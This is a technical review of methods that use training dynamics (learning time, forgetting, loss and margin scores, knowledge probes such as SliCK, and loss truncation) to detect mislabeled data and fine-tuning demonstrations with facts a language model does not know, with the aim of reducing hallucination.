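Learning time is the first epoch at which the model reproduces the target. If that means giving the target a probability above one half, the known fact in the example has a learning time of 2 and the unknown fact has a learning time of 4. If the target only has to be more likely than any other answer, a probability of 0.30 may be enough, and the learning times could be 1 and 3. The measure is coarse under both criteria, since a three-epoch run allows only the values 1, 2, 3 and "never".

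A model may also get an answer right by chance and then get it wrong later. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an example's learning time as the first epoch after which the network always gets it right. Learning times still varied considerably with the random starting point, with a correlation of only 0.52 between different starts.

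Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network loses an answer it had right. With $a_i^{(t)} = 1$ if the network classifies example $i$ correctly on its $t$-th check and 0 if not, the number of forgetting events is

$$n_i = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{(t)} > a_i^{(t+1)}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When they randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the most-forgotten examples were mislabeled ones, and the network forgot every mislabeled example at least once or never learned it.

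Maini and colleagues got much worse results from counting forgetting events. They measured each score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. With 10% of labels wrong, the count had an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the network learns many wrong labels so late that it has little time to forget them. Toneva and colleagues partly avoided this problem by ranking examples that the network never learned as the most forgotten. Their ranking also took tens of epochs to settle, whereas checking an example three times can reveal at most one forgetting event.

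Second-split forgetting, which Maini and colleagues proposed, makes the forgetting happen on purpose. They divide the training set into halves and train a network on the first half until it gets everything right. Then they continue training on the second half alone and record when the network loses each answer from the first:

$$\text{SSFT}_i = \min\left\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t \geq t^*\right\}$$

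where $\hat{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the network's prediction after $t$ epochs on the second half. A low value is suspicious. On CIFAR-10 this score had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.74 for learning time. Mean confidence did just as well, at 0.95, without a second round of training. Maini and colleagues also tried the method on BERT with SST-2, a collection of sentences from movie reviews. All ten of the earliest-forgotten sentences they list had the wrong label, including "Lacks depth", which the dataset labels as positive.

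The method depends on a learning rate in the second round that is high enough for the network to forget some of what it learned, but not so high that it forgets everything.

Second-split forgetting may fail to find unknown facts for a more basic reason. Networks quickly forget a wrong label because the second half of the data contains many similar examples with the right one. Maini and colleagues found that networks forget rare but correctly labeled examples slowly, since little in the second half contradicts them. A demonstration about John Estes resembles these rare examples because no other demonstration gives him a different birth year.

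Forgetting speed could be useful in combination with learning time. Among demonstrations the model learns late, those it forgets quickly may be false, and those it forgets slowly may be true but unknown to the model. But facts about similar names can interfere with each other, as in the Bergadena experiment, so a model might forget some unknown facts quickly too.

### Newer variants

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, try to rescue correct labels that have a high loss only because they are hard to learn. They record the gap between the probability of the assigned label and that of each other class:

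$$d_c(t) = p_y(t) - p_c(t)$$

For each class $c$, the method applies the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of checkpoints to determine whether the later gap is larger more often than chance would predict. An example passes if the gap trends upward for every other class. The method assumes that among images of any given class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one.

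Unknown facts would probably pass this test. In the four-epoch example, the probability of the unknown answer rises at every step, and no other demonstration favors a different answer. The test would be working as intended, since the label is correct, but it would pass the demonstrations that a developer worried about fabrication wants to find. The test might still help separate false demonstrations from unknown ones within the high-loss group. It would need at least four checkpoints, because three values in random order rise throughout one time in six, which is too often to count as evidence at the usual 5% level.

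Another approach is to create wrongly labeled examples and observe how a classifier trains on them. *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DynaCor, a method that copies some of the images, alters the copies slightly and gives each one a random different label. DynaCor trains a classifier on the originals and copies together. At each epoch, it records +1 for an example if the assigned label had the highest score and −1 if it did not. A second network converts each example's sequence of values into a point and learns to arrange the points in two clusters. The center of the "noisy" cluster starts at the average of the corrupted copies' points, and DynaCor flags the original examples whose points end up closer to that center than to the other one.

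The method needs no formula chosen in advance, but it depends on the artificial errors resembling the real ones. Kim and colleagues expect random errors to be easier to spot than natural ones, so they add a training objective that draws the two kinds together. The mismatch would be larger for SFT. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" creates a false demonstration, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model learns a true fact it doesn't know.

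The only one of these newer methods with results on a recent language model is Delora, from Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*. It uses low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that developers can train while leaving the original model unchanged. Delora trains two of them. A penalty on changes to the "clean" adapter grows over time, so it learns mostly early, and a penalty on changes to the "noisy" adapter shrinks, so it learns mostly late. The method keeps an example as clean if

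$$\text{loss}_{\text{clean}}(x_i, y_i) < \text{loss}_{\text{noisy}}(x_i, y_i)$$

The noisy adapter thus supplies a separate cutoff for every example, and nobody has to set one by hand.

Yuan, Chen and Zhang tested Delora on Llama-3.1-8B with text-classification datasets. On Trec, which sorts questions by type, they randomly changed 40% of the labels. Of the examples Delora selected as clean, 99.3% had the correct label, compared with 60.2% for small-loss selection. Since 60% of all the labels were correct, small-loss selection did no better than picking examples at random. With 20% wrong labels, 81.2% of the examples it selected were correct, again about the same as chance. The model may have memorized the labels before the examples were selected, as in epoch 4 of the example, but the comparison is not enough to confirm this.

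To train Delora's detector, however, Yuan, Chen and Zhang asked GPT-4o to label every text and treated the existing labels that matched as correct. When they removed this part of the training, test accuracy on Trec with 40% random noise fell from 97.6% to 92.0%, not far above the 90.2% they got with no noise handling. Using GPT-4o this way would also mislead a search for unknown facts. GPT-4o might confirm that Estes was born in 1987, and the detector would learn to accept a fact that is unknown to the smaller model. Answers from a knowledge probe on a sample of the demonstrations would be better training data for the detector than GPT-4o's labels. Yuan, Chen and Zhang did not test the method on text generation.

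### How the scores rank

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many of these scores under the same conditions. If 20% of a dataset's labels were wrong, each method flagged the 20% of examples it found most suspicious, and they measured what percentage of the wrong labels it missed. They did this in 17 settings, with images and tables of data. The results for five of the image settings are below, with the share of wrong labels in each column heading:

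| Score | CIFAR-10, random errors (20%) | CIFAR-100, errors between paired classes (20%) | CIFAR-10, human errors (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 49.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Mean confidence | 7.6 | 41.4 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Mean margin (AUM) | 7.1 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Number of epochs wrong | 7.6 | 17.7 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
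| Margin of mean probabilities | 7.2 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Learning time | 19.2 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 44.9 | 42.8 |

The most consistent score averages each class's probability over all epochs, then takes the logarithm of the label's average divided by the highest average among the other classes. It was near the top in most settings, though not always the best. Counting the epochs at which the network was wrong did nearly as well on these five.

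Learning time missed more wrong labels than that count did in every one of them. Pickler and colleagues attribute this to fluctuations in the network's predictions. A single lucky epoch permanently sets an example's learning time but changes an average only slightly. Learning time is the most direct measure of how late a model learns an unknown fact, but a developer would probably do better with an average computed from the same record.

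The margin's advantage may not carry over to SFT. It was largest when each class had one particular wrong label that competed with the true one. An unknown fact usually has no such competitor, so it is more like a random error. The averages all performed about equally well with random errors on CIFAR-10. The margin might still help by correcting for the number of plausible answers.

Pickler and colleagues also tested cross-validation, in which several networks each score only examples they did not train on. This took more compute and usually made detection worse. They chose how long to train by accuracy on held-out data, so the scores came from networks that had mostly not yet memorized the wrong labels. The benchmark includes no text and no transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It also covers only scores from ordinary training, so it has no results for second-split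 forgetting, DynaCor or Delora.

### From labels to generated responses

Applying any of these scores to SFT requires deciding what counts as the label. For a short factual answer, the best choice is the part that states the fact, such as "1987" in a sentence about Estes, because averaging over the whole response can hide a fact the model doesn't know.

When a fact takes several tokens, its score depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over them. Suppose a model splits "Hubbard County" into three tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95. The last two are high because the first token makes the rest easy to predict. The total loss is 4.1, but the average per token is only 1.4. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.6, so ranking by average loss would make it look more suspicious than "Hubbard County", even though the model assigns it almost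 12 times the probability.

The total loss avoids this error but grows with the length of the answer. A 30-token answer with a probability of 0.90 on every token has a total loss of 3.2, although no single token is surprising. A reasonable compromise is to use the total for short answers of similar length, and the highest loss on any token in the fact otherwise. Comparing birth years only with other birth years would also remove much of the difference due to question type.

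Scores based on correctness can be computed without generating text. During training, the model predicts each token of the demonstration from the preceding ones. If every token of the answer has the highest predicted probability at its position, greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, will reproduce the answer exactly. The training passes therefore give the loss, the learning time and the number of forgetting events. The margin can be estimated by comparing the first token of the fact with the most likely alternative, but that alternative may be another way to begin the same answer. Asking for all answers in one fixed format reduces this risk.

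A training run already records a loss each time it uses a demonstration, but a one-epoch run uses each demonstration only once. Demonstrations used early have higher losses because the model hasn't learned the format yet. Pausing training at fixed points to score all the demonstrations with the same weights gives a fairer comparison. These points should be closer together at the start, when the losses change fastest, for instance before training and after an eighth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the first epoch.

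Computing losses during these pauses, without updating the weights, takes roughly a third as much computation as ordinary training, so ten complete checks use about as much as three more epochs. That would double the computation for a typical SFT run, though it may still be less than probing every fact with many questions would require.

If the real run is too short to give a useful record, a developer could first do a proxy run, training a copy of the model on the same demonstrations for perhaps ten epochs, recording the scores and then discarding the copy. The developer could then remove or rewrite the flagged demonstrations before the real run, which could still last one to three epochs.

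An experiment on images suggests that scores from one network can be used to choose training data for another. Toneva and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by forgetting events in a network that took two hours to train, then used the ranking to remove 30% of the training images for a larger network that took eight hours. The larger network remained almost as accurate. Using a smaller proxy is riskier for unknown facts, because a smaller language model would not know the same facts as the model being fine-tuned. The proxy should therefore start from the same pre-trained model as the real run.

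A design that uses less compute would train one copy of the model on each half of the demonstrations and have it score the other half. Each copy would learn the format without memorizing the facts it has to score. Cross-validation did poorly in the image benchmark, possibly because each network had fewer examples to learn from. The result could be different for a pre-trained language model, which may need only a few demonstrations to learn a format.

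### Threshold samples and invented facts

A ranking doesn't provide a cutoff for deciding which examples are mislabeled. To set one for AUM, Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabel some examples, which they call threshold samples. In a dataset with $N$ images and $c$ classes, they choose $N/(c+1)$ images at random and assign them to an extra, made-up class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,100 images. The network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, so their AUM values show what values to expect for memorized labels in that dataset.

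The cutoff is the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUM, and every real example at or below it is flagged. A second run with different threshold samples checks the images that served as threshold samples in the first. Each run ends about halfway through normal training, so the two together take about as much compute as one full run. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% for a network trained only on the correctly labeled images. Removing 13% of the original CIFAR-100, with no added errors, lowered the test error by 1.2 points.

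Invented facts could serve the same purpose in SFT, though this is a proposal and not an established method. A developer would make up several hundred people, give each a random birth year, and write demonstrations about them in the same style as the real ones. No model could have learned these answers beforehand, so their scores in a proxy run would show how that model learns an unfamiliar birth year. Real birth-year demonstrations with similar or more suspicious scores would be candidates for unknown examples. Other types of question would need their own invented facts.

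The invented facts must stay out of the real run, because training on them might teach the habit of guessing that the developer wants to prevent. Pleiss and colleagues could put their threshold samples in a class of their own, where they barely affected the other classes, but invented birth years use the same tokens as real ones.

The cutoff would also misclassify some facts. A model may learn a real but obscure person's birth year faster than an invented person's, so some facts it doesn't know would look known. A 99th-percentile cutoff would include the invented facts that the model happened to guess best, and might flag real facts that the model knows only weakly. The developer could check for both kinds of error by running a knowledge probe on a small random sample of the real demonstrations, then adjust the cutoff.

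## Short answers: separating known from unknown facts by learning speed

A developer can trust a learning-speed score only after comparing it with a knowledge probe on the same facts. The closest thing to this comparison is a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, who probed PaLM 2-S's knowledge and then tracked which questions it fitted during fine-tuning. Later work has repeated the main result on newer models.

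### The SliCK probe

Gekhman and colleagues call their 170-answer probe SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Each of its ten prompts begins with a different random set of four questions of the same type, with their answers. For example, "Where is Benedict located?" would follow four other "Where is ... located?" questions.

Each prompt yields one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that lets through some less likely tokens. Let $P_0$ be the share of the ten greedy answers that are correct and $P_{0.5}$ the share of the 160 sampled answers that are correct. The two shares determine the category:

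| Category | Definition | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_0 = 1$ | "Who founded Science of Mind?" The greedy answer is always Ernest Holmes, which is correct. | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_0 < 1$ | "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The greedy answer is sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_{0.5} > 0$ | "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" The greedy answers include film director and actor, but a sample gives journalist, which is correct. | 17% |
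| Unknown | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_{0.5} = 0$ | "Where is Benedict located?" No answer is Hubbard County. | 36% |

To check the Unknown category, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other facts and found that it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. When the probe used fewer than ten sets of solved questions, the category included more questions that the fine-tuned model could answer, so repeating the probe with more sets helps keep those questions out.

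The probe accepts only exact matches with the reference answer. In a sample of 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were correct but more or less specific than the reference. The probe may therefore label some known facts as Unknown because the model words them differently.

SliCK can also class a fact as known when the model doesn't know it. Suppose a model knows nothing about John Estes and guesses his birth year from 20 equally likely years, including the correct one, 1987. The chance that 160 samples all miss 1987 is $0.95^{160}$, or about 0.03%, so the probe would almost certainly class the fact as known. Real models seldom spread their guesses so evenly, and a low temperature concentrates the samples on a few answers. Still, lucky guesses must be more common where few answers are plausible. This may partly explain why only 5% of the "Which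 country is ... located in?" questions in the training data were Unknown, compared with 53% of the questions about where someone was born.

Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with P(True), a score from earlier work. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is "True" or "False". They applied it to the correct answers and classified facts with low scores as unknown. When both methods labeled the same number of test questions unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer many more of the questions labeled by P(True) than of those labeled by SliCK. They describe this analysis as preliminary. The comparison also favors SliCK, because SliCK and the test of the fine-tuned model both require the model to produce an answer, whereas P(True) only requires it to recognize one.

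### Facts a model holds but cannot recall

The main objection to SliCK is that producing an answer differs from recognizing it, so a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it in 170 attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and measured how often a given score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

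One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The published example includes two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations for other questions ranked all eight.

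Over all the questions, this classifier's ranking score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) beat the other output-based scores in every setting, which fits the idea that models recognize more facts than they can produce.

For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked that answer first. All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions, so about one in six of the facts that even this sampling probe would call unknown may be stored in the model. If the same held for SliCK's labels, a score that perfectly identified missing facts would appear to miss about 16% of the facts labeled unknown.

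Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored a fact by giving them the Wikipedia passage in which it appears, cut off just before the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both frontier models of late 2025, supplied 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts this way, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when asked directly. Letting such models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

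These figures exaggerate the problem for SliCK. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, including two reversed questions that asked for the subject. SliCK needs only one correct answer in 170 to class a fact as known, so it would class many of the facts they counted as not recalled as MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. The objection is also weaker for small models, which lack many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

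Whether a fact the model has stored but can't recall should count as unknown depends on what a demonstration of it teaches. If the model has stored John Estes's birth year, training on "1987" might teach it to retrieve the year, in which case removing the demonstration would be a mistake. Learning speed could be the better guide here, since a stored fact should be easier to fit than a missing one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but an experiment with medical codes suggests it.

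### Known facts first

Gekhman and colleagues used 12 question types from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels. They dropped questions with several correct answers and made sure that no entity appeared in both the training and the test data. The training sets differed in their share of Unknown questions, but each had 6,142 questions and the same mix of question types.

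They decided against using invented facts because an invented person is unfamiliar to the model, while most new facts concern familiar subjects, such as a real person whose birthplace the model doesn't know. Giving a real person a false birthplace would not help either, because the model may know the true one and would then be revising a fact instead of learning a new one. Using invented people to set a cutoff for real demonstrations raises the same concern about familiarity, since the model may learn facts about them more slowly than real unknown facts.

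Training updated all the model's weights for 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every answer in the training set. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. With every mixture, the model at that peak had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model fitted the remaining unknown examples. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower gave consistent results.

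*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats the experiment with Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller Qwen model trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on the known ones within one or two epochs and learned the unknown ones afterward. The researchers left out MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions, which made up 38% of their development data, so the separation is probably cleaner than a developer would see in practice. It is also less useful than it looks, because one prompt per question would have separated these two groups before training. By definition, the model's first greedy answer is right for every HighlyKnown question and wrong for every Unknown one.

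The intermediate cases matter more, and *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) provides some evidence on them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes are about as arbitrary as birth years. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one was correct. They then recorded the first epoch at which the greedy answer was correct.

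The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes for which it had latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs to learn the rest. Among codes it had not yet learned, those with latent knowledge were about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next, averaged over the run and adjusted for how common the term and code are in medical sources. The model also learned faster when it had more latent knowledge, averaging 1.0 epoch when at least 10% of the samples were correct and 3.4 epochs when fewer were. Knowledge too weak to show up in 50 samples seems likely to speed up learning too.

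But the two groups overlapped in learning speed. The model learned codes without latent knowledge fastest around epoch 4, at almost 10% of them per epoch, and did not finish learning the partly known codes until about epoch 10. Any cutoff late enough to treat all the partly known codes as known would also have included many unknown ones. Terms with more disease annotations in the medical database were also learned faster, even after adjusting for latent knowledge. Either popularity itself speeds up learning, or the more popular codes were partly known and the 50 samples did not reveal it.

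### What fitting an unknown example costs

Gekhman and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how the fitted examples affect test accuracy. After each epoch of each run, they counted the known and unknown training examples that the model answered correctly, $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$, and divided both by the size of the training set, $|D|$. The fitted equation for test accuracy, in percent, is

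$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Fitting unknown examples is thus associated with a loss of accuracy about as large as the gain from fitting the same number of known ones. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

If half the facts in a training set are unknown, and the model has fitted 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, the equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05, or 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this mixture were 43.0% at the best checkpoint and 38.8% at the end. Both predictions are two or three points too low, but the predicted drop of 3.4 points is roughly the same size as the measured drop of 4.2.

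They fitted the same equation to seven question types that did not appear in training, such as "Who founded ...?" The coefficients were smaller (3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones), with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Training on unknown locations can therefore hurt answers about who founded an organization. This is some of the better evidence that training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing, since direct interference between similar facts should be weaker across question types.

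Lower accuracy here mostly means more fabrication. The test facts do not appear in the training data, so the model can answer only from what it already knew, and a drop means it now gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. The regression does not prove that fitting unknown examples causes the drop, because the model fits more of them the longer it trains, and long training could itself lower accuracy. However, accuracy barely fell over long runs on known examples alone, which is evidence against that explanation. The high $R^2$ values also deserve some caution, since successive epochs of one run are not independent observations.

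### From a group difference to a detector

A large difference between group averages doesn't guarantee that a detector will be accurate. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly unknown, and recall is the share of unknown examples that are flagged. If $\pi$ is the share of the data that is unknown, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of known examples flagged by mistake, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

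Suppose that a developer stops at the best checkpoint and flags every example that the model has not fitted. As an illustration, assume that this catches 85% of the unknown examples and 10% of the known ones. These values are consistent with what Gekhman and colleagues describe, but they are assumptions, not measurements. Applied to 10,000 demonstrations, they give:

| | 36% unknown | 5% unknown |
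|---|---|---|
| Unknown examples flagged | 3,060 of 3,600 | 425 of 500 |
| Known examples flagged | 640 of 6,400 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |

The detector behaves the same way in both cases, but when unknown examples are rare, more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. To reach 80% precision when 5% of the examples are unknown, it would have to flag only about 1% of the known examples instead of 10%.

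A low share of unknown facts is realistic. By Calderon and colleagues' test, the frontier models of late 2025 lacked only 2% to 5% of Wikipedia facts. Precision would also vary within a single dataset. In EntityQuestions, the same detection rates would give 90% precision for questions about birthplaces and 29% for questions about which country a place is in. A fact flagged for late learning is therefore less likely to be unknown when the model already knows most of the facts in the data.

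The AUC would not show this problem, because it does not depend on how common unknown examples are. A single cutoff that catches 85% of one group and 10% of the other gives a seemingly good AUC of 0.875 in both columns.

No published study appears to report the precision, recall or AUC of learning time, or of any other training-dynamics score, against a knowledge probe. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report average learning times and relative rates. Their data would be a poor test of precision because their figures imply that the model had latent knowledge of only 7% or 8% of the codes, so flagging every code as unknown would have been right more than 90% of the time.

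Two other methods come close. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) probes a model's correctness and certainty on each question, fine-tunes it briefly on the questions it knows best, and probes it again. The method uses the change between the two probes as its signal, so it still needs probing as well as training. *AURORA* (2026) trains a classifier on the weight changes that each text would cause, and finds that they differ between hallucinated and faithful text. Its tests use standard hallucination benchmarks, where a true answer would presumably count as faithful even if the model didn't know it.

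In one run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. By the end, the model had fitted 94.6% of the known facts and 1.0% of the unknown ones. Flagging the unfitted facts would therefore have given a recall of roughly 99% and, with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, a precision of roughly 95%. If only 5% of the facts were unknown, precision would be roughly 49%. These figures suggest an upper limit more than a typical result, because these were easy cases that a single greedy answer could have separated.

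Real instruction data also contains examples that models fit late for other reasons. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo2 models on ten datasets until the training loss leveled off, then tested them on their own training examples. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned, meaning the model chose the right answer in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts.

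Xue and colleagues identified five causes of unfitted examples, one of which was missing knowledge. The others were a firm belief in the model that contradicts the demonstration, contradictions within the training data, later examples overwriting earlier ones, and rare or complicated patterns that needed more training than they got. Any of these could cause an example to be flagged as late-learned. They tested the models in a multiple-choice format that differed from the training format, which may have caused some of the failures. Even so, a developer who deleted every unfitted example as "unknown" would probably delete many that the model could have used.

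### The cost of probing directly

Gekhman and colleagues ran more than 15 million inference steps to categorize their full dataset. Training to the best checkpoint took only 5 to 10 passes over the data, so measuring learning speed appears to take far less compute, though how much less depends on how efficiently the probe runs.

Suppose the four solved questions take 60 tokens, the new question 10 and the answer 3. Processing the whole prompt again for each of the 170 answers takes 12,410 tokens per question. Ten epochs of training on the question and answer use about as much compute as processing 390 tokens, if training uses three times as much compute per token, so the probe uses about 32 times as much as training. But each prompt can be processed once for all 17 of its answers, which reduces the probe to 1,210 tokens, or about three times the compute of training. Generating answers one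 token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does, so the ratio in hardware time would be somewhat higher.

A developer who only needs to separate known from unknown facts can save more compute by stopping at the first correct answer. A HighlyKnown fact then needs only one greedy answer, which takes about as much compute as training on it for two epochs. Ten greedy answers per question would narrow the unknown candidates to 53% of the EntityQuestions data, and about two-thirds of those would be Unknown by SliCK's standard. Only the candidates would need the 160 samples. The replication on Qwen and Llama used only 20 attempts per question, with three solved examples in each prompt.

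With this shortcut, probing requires fewer answers as unknown facts become rarer. The 170 attempts on each Unknown question alone add an average of 61 answers per question in the whole dataset when 36% are Unknown, and 8.5 when 5% are. Probing therefore requires the fewest answers on datasets where late-learning flags are least precise.

Combining the two methods would not save much either. If a developer probed only the flagged examples in the 5% case, the probe would clear the 950 known ones and precision would be high again. But it would still need all 170 attempts for each of the 425 flagged unknown examples, and it would miss the 75 that the model had fitted early. According to the regression, already fitted examples are the ones that reduce accuracy.

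For short factual answers, learning speed is mainly worth using when the training run is happening anyway and the developer lacks the budget for even a few prompts per question. Compared with prompting, it should save more on long responses, which contain many separate claims to probe.

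## Long responses: loss per example and loss per token

The longer a response is, the less a single unknown name or date affects its average loss. Suppose a 200-token biography includes John Estes's birth year. That token might have a loss of 0.1 if the model has learned the year and 4.6 if it hasn't. The response's average loss then differs by 4.5/200, or about 0.02. In a ten-token answer, the difference would be 0.45.

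Average losses also vary with vocabulary, format and subject. If we assume this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the unknown year raises the average by about a ninth of a standard deviation. With normal distributions, the AUC would be 0.53, barely better than chance. The biography would need about nine unknown facts to raise its average by one standard deviation. Total loss doesn't help, because it also adds up the variation in the other 199 tokens.

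Scoring a response by its highest token loss avoids the dilution, but an unexpected adjective can have as high a loss as an unknown year, and a long response has many places for one. A useful score therefore has to identify the tokens that state facts. The closest tests of this idea come from work on summarization.

### Loss truncation

Summarization researchers call a training summary noisy if it contains something the source text does not support. This is different from an unknown example, because a model may know an unsupported fact from pre-training, and it can copy a supported fact it has never seen. But when a summary includes an unsupported fact that the model doesn't know, the model has no basis for producing it, as with Estes's birth year.

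Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles, and found that 35% required information missing from the article, such as the word "Thursday" in one about a Microsoft software release. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% required missing information. The losses appear to be totals for each headline, so some of the gap may reflect longer headlines. They pointed out that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability must also make up dates for other articles, which is close to Schulman's argument about chatbots.

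Their method, loss truncation, is a form of small-loss selection for generated text. It begins with ordinary training on all the examples. It then computes a cutoff $q$ from the last 10,000 losses, chosen so that a share $c$ of them lie above it, and ignores every example above the cutoff:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trunc}} = \ell(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\ell(x,y) < q\right]$$

On Gigaword they set $c$ to 0.6. If the 300 headlines were typical, at least two in five of the ignored headlines had no unsupported content.

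Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with a bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the model's outputs and human ones, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap:

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

The KL term measures how poorly the model $\hat p$ fits the examples that remain after truncation, $p_t$. If the model gives a single human summary a probability of zero, ordinary loss becomes infinite, but this bound stays finite as long as that summary is among the ignored ones. At $c = 0.6$, however, the last two terms add to 1.56. TV cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the Gigaword model, and the support for truncation there comes from the experiment.

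The experiment measured factuality by having crowd workers rate how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary baseline and 3.63 for the human headlines. But Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many headlines from the truncated model and picked from the 10% with the lowest loss, so the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from truncation. The model was also an LSTM, an older type of network than current language models use.

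Kang and Hashimoto begin with a period of ordinary training because early losses can't be used to tell good examples from bad ones, and because even a bad example can teach fluent writing. This could be a weakness for preventing fabrication, because if a model learns to guess during this period, truncation would start too late to prevent the habit.

### Masking tokens

*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tracked what two pre-trained models, BART and PEGASUS, learned during fine-tuning. One of the datasets was XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Earlier work had found unsupported content in about 70% of XSum's training summaries. As training on XSum went on, the models' own summaries gradually contained more factual errors, according to an automatic classifier.

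For an article about a suspect package at a political office, the model learned to predict "package" early and the unsupported word "Party" later. Goyal and colleagues report that unsupported words generally had lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training, but they don't report how accurately this difference identifies unsupported words.

They then trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, and for another 5,000 they ignored the half of the tokens with the highest losses. The classifier found fewer errors in the resulting model's summaries than in those from ordinary training. Ignoring whole summaries with high losses did not reduce errors. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since a 20-word summary might contain only three or four wrong words.

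One training summary says that the rugby player Jack Lam, a Bristol flanker, has signed a two-year contract until 2018. The source article doesn't give his first name, his position or the end date. Masking removed "Jack" and "2018" from the loss, but only the first part of "flanker", because the ending is easy to predict after "flank". At one point it also removed "Bristol", which the article does mention.

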